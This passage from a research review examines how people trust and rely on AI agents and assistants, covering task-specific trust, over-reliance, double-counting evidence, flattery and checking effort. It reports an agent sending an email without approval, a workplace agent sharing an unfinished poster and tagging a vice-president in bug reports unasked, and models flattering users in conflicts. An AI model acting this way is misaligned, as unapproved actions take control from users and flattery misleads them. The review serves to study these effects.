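The regret is easy to believe, but the explanation for the fall in trust is less certain. Students rated the email as the least successful of the five tasks, so they may have trusted the agent less partly because it wrote a worse email. The researchers also inferred students' regret from written answers to a question that invited them to name a problem, rather than having them rate it. All 20 students did name the same problem, however.

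Pochampally and colleagues suggest that trust fell because the email couldn't be undone and another person would see it, rather than because the stakes were high. As evidence, they point to the assignment check, which had higher stakes but caused no such fall. In that task, however, the agent only told the student which file to submit, and the student could look at the file and decide what to do. The two tasks therefore differed in whether the agent advised or acted, as well as in their stakes, and Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the possible causes.

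The professor was also fictional, and the email went to a test account. Students might have objected more strongly if a real professor had received it. But trust might not have fallen if OpenClaw had shown them a draft.

### Different ratings can still share a starting point

From these results, Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people adjust their trust to the task instead of holding one level of trust in the agent. Trust could still carry over between tasks, though. Suppose two students use the same agent to find a deadline. It succeeds for Ana, who rates her trust at 4.4, and fails for Ben, who rates his at 3.4. Both then have it send an email and rate their trust 0.8 lower for that task, at 3.6 and 2.6. Both have adjusted their trust to the task, but Ana still trusts the agent one point more than Ben does because it found the deadline for her and not for him.

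To detect this, researchers have to give people different experiences in the first task. In the OpenClaw study, everyone began with the same task, which the agent nearly always did well, and did the other tasks in the same order. Trust rose back to 3.95 for the internship task, which came straight after the email task, so the email evidently didn't destroy trust in the agent's other work. But no group skipped the email, so we can't tell whether people would have trusted the internship advice more without it.

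Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people may carry over a general sense of how competent an agent is, but decide task by task how much freedom to give it. For example, a good choice of supplier could raise the marketing manager's opinion of the AI's writing, and she might still insist on seeing every email. The survey in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* also fits this view. Students trusted ChatGPT less for creative tasks than for factual ones, but those who trusted it more with factual or demanding tasks tended to trust it more overall. However, general optimism about AI could produce the same correlation.

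None of these ratings measures what people would do. The students in the OpenClaw study had to use the agent for every task, so they couldn't show distrust by refusing. People who want to be asked for approval also may not read the request, since many developers approve agents' actions without close review.

People may not notice the gap between what they say and what they do, either. After the session, Ma and colleagues asked their 20 professionals again how involved they usually are when they work with AI. Only four changed their rating, though half of the 20 had been less involved in the session than they had said.

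### Answering first, initiative later

Some employees say they deliberately use an agent's record on one kind of work to decide whether to let it do another. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company had added to their group chats and documents. The agent answered requests and could also act without being asked, for instance by filing bug reports, proposing meetings or sending people private messages. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams.

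Several of them thought the agent should earn the right to take the initiative. "If you don't trust it on reactivity, proactivity is very scary," one said. Another compared it to a junior employee, who gets easy tasks first and more freedom after doing them well. One team treated the agent like a new hire and kept it inside their own chat, where they could correct its mistakes. This process could end early if the agent started badly. One person learned "not to trust it" and began ignoring it.

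The manager might follow the same rule by letting her AI run mailings once it has answered enough questions well. Whether that is wise depends on how closely the two abilities are related. When somebody asks for a document, they have already decided that sharing it is useful. An agent acting on its own initiative has to judge that itself, and this agent often judged badly. It found a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month when someone asked for it. But it also gave colleagues a link to a poster that its author wasn't ready to show, and tagged a vice-president in 16 bug reports, without being asked to do either.

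One employee found it confusing that the agent did some things very well and others very badly, because people are rarely so uneven. The agent's initiative also helped at least once, when it found a fault in a way that an employee thought no human would have tried.

These are people's accounts of how their trust developed, and Qadri and colleagues did not track whether good answers led teams to give the agent more freedom. The agent could take the initiative from the start, so employees who said it should have earned that freedom were often describing what they wished had happened. Some co-authors had also built the agent, although separate researchers from the same company ran the interviews.

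### Six conditions, graded

These studies and the earlier ones suggest six conditions that could determine whether trust built in decision tasks carries over to other work. A condition can change how much people trust or rely on an AI within a task, or how much of their earlier trust they bring to that task. In the table, "moderate" support for an effect comes from several experiments, or from one in which people made choices with something at stake. "Weak" support comes from ratings, surveys, interviews or indirect comparisons.

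| Condition | Evidence that it matters within a task | Evidence that it changes carry-over |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as one agent | Not applicable | Weak |
| Similarity of the tasks | Not applicable | Moderate, but only for robots |
| Ability to check the result | Weak | None |
| Reversibility and visibility to others | Weak | None |
| Authorship | Weak | None |
| Confidence in one's own skill | Moderate | None |

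People may carry more trust between tasks if they think the same AI is doing both. This effect is unknown because no group in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues believed it had a new assistant for each task. When one AI system fails, people also blame other AI systems, which suggests that distrust, at least, can spread without a shared identity.

Similarity between tasks has the best support, from the experiments with the household robot, the self-driving car and the drone, though the spaceship study found a much less consistent pattern. It is also hard to say how similar a supplier decision is to a campaign. The manager may think of both as marketing, or of one as analysis and the other as writing.

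Being able to check the result makes delegation safer, so the manager might hand over a campaign she can read even if she has little trust in the AI. Checking also gives her fresh evidence, which could replace what she believed before. This assumes that people can tell when they have checked properly. Ma and colleagues had participants review a flawed analysis without AI. Of these participants, 70% noticed that the analysis left out people who didn't use the tool it was about, which the text stated openly. Nobody noticed that it interpreted a correlation of almost exactly zero as negative, because that required comparing the words with the numbers. One designer in the study kept reading the agent's work while admitting that she couldn't really pick out problems in it.

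The OpenClaw study is the main evidence on reversibility and visibility. It is supported by the surveyed developers who wanted firm limits and a way to undo mistakes before giving agents more autonomy. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, one person wanted an agent to find free times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment." Only 8.8% of the written answers in that survey explicitly asked for a right to review, approve or overrule the agent, whereas all 20 OpenClaw students complained about the unapproved email. People may not think to ask for a veto until they have watched an agent act without one. The difference may also reflect the questions, since the students had just answered one about risk, while the survey asked how people would like the AI to do the task.

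People can refuse help from an AI they trust completely because they want the work to be their own, as the comic authors' complaints about a loss of agency suggest. Wheeler and colleagues measured a related worry, that life would be less exciting or fulfilling if an AI did the task. Preference for automation was 0.08 points lower for each extra point of worry on a five-point scale, and 0.47 points higher for each extra point of trust. The effect of worry is small, but it is an average over tasks such as adjusting the heating, which few people consider an expression of who they are. It could be much larger for a novelist deciding whether to keep a paragraph.

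Confidence in one's own skill has moderate support within tasks because Biswas and colleagues linked it to real delegation, not just ratings. The evidence on skill itself is mixed. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the four people who gave the agent critical guidance were all experts, but three of the eight experts left so much to the agent that they could answer none of the questions about what it had built.

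## Why do people rely on AI partners too much?

A person deciding whether to rely on an AI has to judge how likely it is to be right, how likely they are to be right without it, and how serious a mistake would be. Ibrahim and colleagues use these three judgements to organise the causes of over-reliance. A language model's confident tone or flattery mostly makes people overrate the AI. The product's design, such as a screen that gives no sign of uncertainty, can do the same and can also make mistakes seem less serious. People's own circumstances, such as a lack of time or expertise, affect how much they trust their own answer and how much effort they think the task deserves.

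If a marketing manager approves a weak slogan written by an AI, she may have overestimated the AI, doubted her own taste, or not cared enough to check the slogan carefully. A warning about the AI's errors might help in the first case but would do little in the other two.

### A ready answer

People are less willing to say they don't know when they have an AI's answer in front of them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the advice, which came from the language model Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

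In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and the rate fell from 35% to 1%. Only one experiment measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. People who declined presumably reported little confidence, but they account for only 17% of the responses without AI, too few to explain the gap.

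The fourth experiment, with 843 people, also varied whether money was at stake. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The wrong answers in this table are what remains after subtracting the other two columns:

| | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
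| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Without money at stake, access to the AI raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. About 30 of those points came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer, and about 17 from people who would otherwise have been right. People therefore relied on the AI for more than filling gaps in their knowledge.

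With money at stake, answering pays only if a person is more likely to be right than wrong. On average, people with AI lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without it. Those with AI would have done better to decline every question. Even so, the payments led people to ask for the AI's advice on 4.5 questions instead of 5.3, decline more often and get more answers right. These people saw a reminder of the payments before every question. In an earlier experiment, which explained the payments only at the start, money raised accuracy but didn't significantly change how often people declined.

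Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people who have a fluent answer available set a lower bar for how much they need to know before responding. They acknowledge that people may instead have trusted the AI, or felt that answering was less risky once they had an answer in front of them. Trust could explain much of this behaviour, because someone who thought the AI was 75% likely to be right had good reason to answer, even with money at stake.

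Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the AI can't have been sensible delegation, because its advice was wrong. But the participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. Three more advanced models all failed on one of the six questions but were often right about the others, so people used to such models had some grounds for expecting a good answer. These questions also can't show how often people over-rely on AI in ordinary use, and nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

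### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the marketing manager has to choose between two suppliers, North and South, and at first has no idea which is better. A trade report alone would make North three times as likely as South to be the better choice. Her factory visits alone would make South five times as likely as North. If the two sources are independent, together they give odds of 5 to 3 in favour of South.

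She then asks her AI, which has read only the trade report, and it recommends North. The recommendation adds no new evidence, but if she treats it as independent, she counts the report twice. The odds become 3 × 3 to 5, or 9 to 5, in favour of North, and she chooses the worse option.

Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a mathematical model of it. In the model, the person and the AI each hold a set of clues, and some of the AI's clues are ones the person already has. The model expresses evidence as the logarithm of the odds, so that independent pieces of evidence add up. A person who ignores the overlap decides by this total:

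total evidence = her own evidence + weight × the AI's evidence

Kong and colleagues call the weight "trust", but it is closer to reliance, because it describes how much a person uses the AI's evidence. At a weight of 1, she takes that evidence at face value. The AI can then make her less accurate than she would be alone only if she already has more than half of its evidence. In general, this overlap has to exceed 1 − weight/2. The AI also has to be weaker than she is, because a strong one adds enough new information to make up for counting the shared evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) had already reached a similar conclusion, that people who double-count still gain from an AI if the overlap is low.

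Giving the AI's recommendation less weight can protect a person who counts the same evidence twice. If the manager gave the recommendation a quarter of its weight, the odds of North over South would be about 4 to 5, and she would stay with South.

The average harm in the model is small. Someone who is right 76% of the time alone and takes the AI's evidence at face value is still right about 75% of the time in the worst case, even if the AI knows nothing she doesn't. The loss can be larger if she gives the AI more weight than it deserves.

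MIT publicized the study in November 2026 with a press release, WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*. According to the release, a person who ignores a large overlap will do worse with the AI than either would alone. The paper's analysis of complete neglect rules this out. When double-counting makes a team do worse than the person alone, the AI is the weaker partner, so the team still does at least as well as the AI alone.

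Kong and colleagues also reanalysed ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, two language models from 2024. They estimated that people already had about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's. People gave the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.285, and at that weight double-counting would do harm only if the overlap were above 86%. They also ruled out that people ignored the overlap completely.

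The model explains how double-counting could cause over-reliance, but these data show little sign of it. A direct test would give some people an AI that had read the same documents as they had, and others an equally accurate AI that had read different ones. In the trivia tournament, teams usually kept a wrong answer when one of their AIs repeated it and the other had the right one. This hints at double-counting, but the teams may simply have gone with the majority.

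Kong and colleagues propose training AI systems to supply what their users don't know, as well as to be more accurate. For a single decision, the manager could first ask the AI what it had read, then decide whether to count its answer as a second opinion.

### Length, confidence and flattery

People judge an AI's answer partly by how it reads. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be right, using only the answers and their explanations. With the models' normal explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, they were more confident in the right one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, were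 higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time, so the explanations left out useful information the models had about their own errors.

The researchers then varied the length and wording of the explanations. The longest were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest were bare statements of about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." People had more confidence in answers with longer explanations but were no better at spotting wrong answers. Wording also had a strong effect on confidence, which was lowest when an answer began with "I am not sure", higher when the model was "somewhat sure", and highest when it was "sure".

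This suggests that making the model's wording match its internal confidence could help. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the cases where the two happened to match. People's confidence then tracked the model's accuracy more closely, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, and knowing that answer A is doubtful doesn't tell a person whether to choose B, C or D. An accurate "I am not sure" may be more useful when people can decline to answer or look for another source.

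Flattery can raise people's trust in an AI without making the AI any better. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, which is excessive agreement or flattery. They gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

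In three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues compared flattering AI replies with non-flattering ones. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each talked to an AI about a real conflict in their own life. Those given the flattering AI rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people trusted the flattering AI more and were more inclined to use it again. In an earlier preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found that the flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or how that person might see it.

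A warm, humanlike style did not have the same effect. One experiment varied style separately from flattery, and a warm reply changed people's judgements no more than a machine-like one. Telling people that a human had written the reply also made no detectable difference. In the trust game, people did not send more money to a more humanlike chatbot, and users did not accept detectably more impossible uses for a paperclip when the model had information about them. Reliance seems to depend more on what the AI tells people about themselves than on how friendly or familiar it is.

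To reduce flattery, an AI would therefore have to disagree with people when they are wrong; making its tone more neutral would do little. People may not like the disagreement, since participants in the experiments preferred the flattering AI. Developers also often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that this training can increase flattery, and that raters often prefer confident answers whether or not those answers are right.

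Cheng and colleagues measured stated trust and intended use, so their results don't show how much people would actually rely on the AI. The usual measures of reliance might also miss the effect, because they leave out cases where the AI agrees with the person. If the manager's AI praises a weak slogan, the praise may stop her from writing a better one. If she treats that praise as a second opinion, she is also counting her own view twice.

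### The effort of checking

Accepting an AI's work takes less effort than checking it. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people have limited time and attention, so they may accept output unchecked when checking it would take too much of either, even if they don't much trust the AI. One remedy is to use cognitive forcing functions, which make people stop and think before they can accept the output. These come from fields such as medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or have to consider another diagnosis before settling on one. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that it reduced over-reliance compared with giving people explanations, but people disliked the versions that worked best.

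Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which 214 people reviewed five pieces of AI writing, including an analysis of product reviews and a persuasive essay. Each piece came with the plan the AI had followed. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One had an incorrect step, one left out a necessary step, and one included irrelevant steps.

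After a first look, some participants had to pick a step in the plan and work out what the AI had assumed. Others had to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked a button to proceed. Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers checked whether it identified the planted error.

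People who received the assumptions prompt missed the fewest errors, and those who received the what-if prompt missed the most. In interviews with 12 other people, one participant described not knowing where to start checking a draft. After seeing the assumptions prompt, this participant went back to a step in the plan and found that it depended on information the AI hadn't been given.

However, only the difference between the two prompts was statistically significant. Neither prompt group differed significantly from the control group, so the main results don't show that the assumptions prompt works better than no prompt.

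When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks in a second analysis, the order of the four groups reversed exactly, and the assumptions prompt was associated with lower odds of accurate feedback than no prompt (odds ratio 0.45). People also now appeared to judge tasks with planted errors more accurately than other tasks, rather than less. The analysis may have predicted inaccurate feedback by mistake. If so, its results would agree with the simpler ones, and the assumptions prompt would have clearly done better than no prompt. As the results stand, its benefit is uncertain.

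Using both prompts had no detectable benefit over using the assumptions prompt alone. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that two prompts may divide people's attention and demand more effort without making errors easier to find. Participants did find the pair more mentally demanding than the assumptions prompt. The what-if prompt always came second, so it could also have distracted them from a problem they had just begun to notice. Participants still rated the pair as more helpful than either prompt alone, so a company that chose a design by asking its users would probably pick the wrong one.

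The participants also had more reason to look for problems than most people at work, because reviewing the drafts was their whole task and they could earn a bonus for good feedback. Someone with many drafts to approve in little time may answer such prompts automatically, much as users of coding agents approve almost every permission request.

### Paying for originality

Another remedy is to make effort more worthwhile. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) tested this in two experiments on creative writing. In the first, 200 people wrote a short story, and in the second, 400 people wrote a pitch for a digital camera. Half had an AI assistant, which they had to use at least once but could otherwise use as they liked. The researchers promised half of the writers a bonus for technical quality and the other half one for being among the most original.

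Jo and Raghavan measured how much of each final text came from the AI. In the pitches, they counted a three-word sequence as the AI's if it had appeared in the AI's output but not in the writer's request. Unlike the overlap measure in the Venice experiment, this excludes wording that writers had given the AI.

The typical writer with an AI assistant took 87% of the pitch from the assistant when the bonus was for quality, and 67% when it was for originality. Writers offered the originality bonus kept less of the assistant's wording, and their pitches differed more from one another on six of the seven measures of meaning and style. Their stories also tended to be more varied, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even with the bonus for originality, writers with AI produced less varied work than writers without AI.

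Putting more effort into requests to the AI did not necessarily make the writing more varied. In the story experiment, writers seeking the originality bonus spent up to 50% longer writing their requests, but their stories were not much more varied. In the pitch experiment, writers seeking the bonus put little extra effort into their requests, yet the gain in variety was larger. Jo and Raghavan conclude that much of the variety came from people's own editing. Most writers asked for at least one complete draft, and the first drafts were much more alike than the final texts. Many of the AI's stories began with "I woke up".

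The difference between 87% and 67% doesn't show that the first group relied on the AI too much. A pitch has to describe a camera's features clearly, and the AI may have done that well. The writers paid for originality scored somewhat lower on technical quality. Incentives therefore affect both how much people rely on the AI and how much reliance is too much. If the manager's company rewards her for sending campaigns out on time, keeping most of the AI's draft may be what the company wants.

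The experiments also changed how people earned the bonus, along with the goal. The originality bonus went only to the top writers in a competition, while everyone who met a standard could earn the quality bonus. Competition might have made people edit more even if originality hadn't been the aim. Jo and Raghavan had also planned the main comparisons of variety in advance, but the comparison of how much text people kept was exploratory.

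### When people rely too little

Many people use good AI advice less than they should. In the ChatBench data, AI help raised accuracy from 61% to 82%. But GPT-4o alone got 88% of its questions right, and people with its help got 85%. When people's first answer differed from GPT-4o's, they followed GPT-4o's about 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues calculated that a rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right would have followed GPT-4o's 92% of the time and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points.

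The weight of 0.285 means, roughly, that people treated an answer with a 95% chance of being right as if it had a 70% chance. Marcoccia and colleagues cite similar, older findings that people typically move only about a third of the way towards a human adviser's estimate, even when moving further would make them more accurate.

However, the calculation may exaggerate how unreasonable people were. Kong and colleagues measured the AI's reliability on each question by having it answer up to 50 times, but participants saw only one response and couldn't know how often the AI would have given the same answer. Participants in the film experiments couldn't know that the AI would almost always be wrong. People may have relied too little on the AI in Kong's study and too much on the one in the film experiments because they had no good way to tell the two apart.

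The same rule would have lowered accuracy by 1.4 points for people working with Llama, the weaker model. Kong and colleagues suggest that these people gained from reading the AI's reasoning, which the rule did not use. So telling people to trust AI more would not help all of them.

When people know little about a subject, following the AI may be the best they can do. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants took the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They would have done slightly better by always following the model, even though it was right only about half of the time overall.

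Accepting every answer from a much stronger AI can be the right policy even though some answers are wrong. Suppose the manager's AI is right 98% of the time and she can't tell which 2% is wrong. If she accepts everything, a measure that counts only wrong advice would put her over-reliance at 100%. Yet checking everything could easily be worse. If each check takes ten minutes and a missed error takes her an hour to fix, checking saves at most 1.2 minutes per answer on average. Checking makes more sense when an error would do more harm, such as sending the wrong price to four thousand customers.

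Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of widespread over-reliance on language models outside experiments, and that known cases of harm are often isolated. They think the evidence is limited partly because researchers lack good ways to measure over-reliance, and argue that errors become harder to notice as AI improves. They may be right, but poor measurement would hide under-reliance as well.

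### Which causes apply to creative work?

Incentives are the best-supported explanation in both kinds of task. Money led people to ask for the AI's advice less often when they answered questions about films, and the originality bonus led people to keep less of its text when they wrote pitches. Jo and Raghavan also cite an experiment by Holstein and colleagues in which different incentives substantially reduced over-reliance in decision tasks. But keeping the AI's text differs from accepting a wrong answer because it isn't clearly a mistake.

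Some evidence suggests that prompting people to think reduces their overreliance on AI in decision tasks. Ghosh and colleagues extended these prompts to writing, but participants only reviewed the AI's drafts, which contained planted errors for them to find. They did not have to make more subjective judgments, such as whether an essay was dull.

The experiments on length and stated confidence all used questions with right answers. An AI doesn't usually attach an explanation or a confidence level to a story, though it may recommend one of three plots with a paragraph of praise. Flattery clearly affects how people judge their own behaviour in a conflict, but that is neither a creative task nor a decision with an answer they can look up. It is not known whether flattery makes writers keep worse drafts.

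A ready answer might matter even more in creative work, because the closest a writer can come to answering "I don't know" is to leave the page blank. Most of the writers in Jo and Raghavan's study asked for a complete draft, and the finished texts tended to contain either a lot of the AI's wording or very little. A writer who would have waited for a better idea may settle for the first one the AI offers. To test this, researchers could let writers leave a story unfinished and see whether fewer do so when they have an AI.
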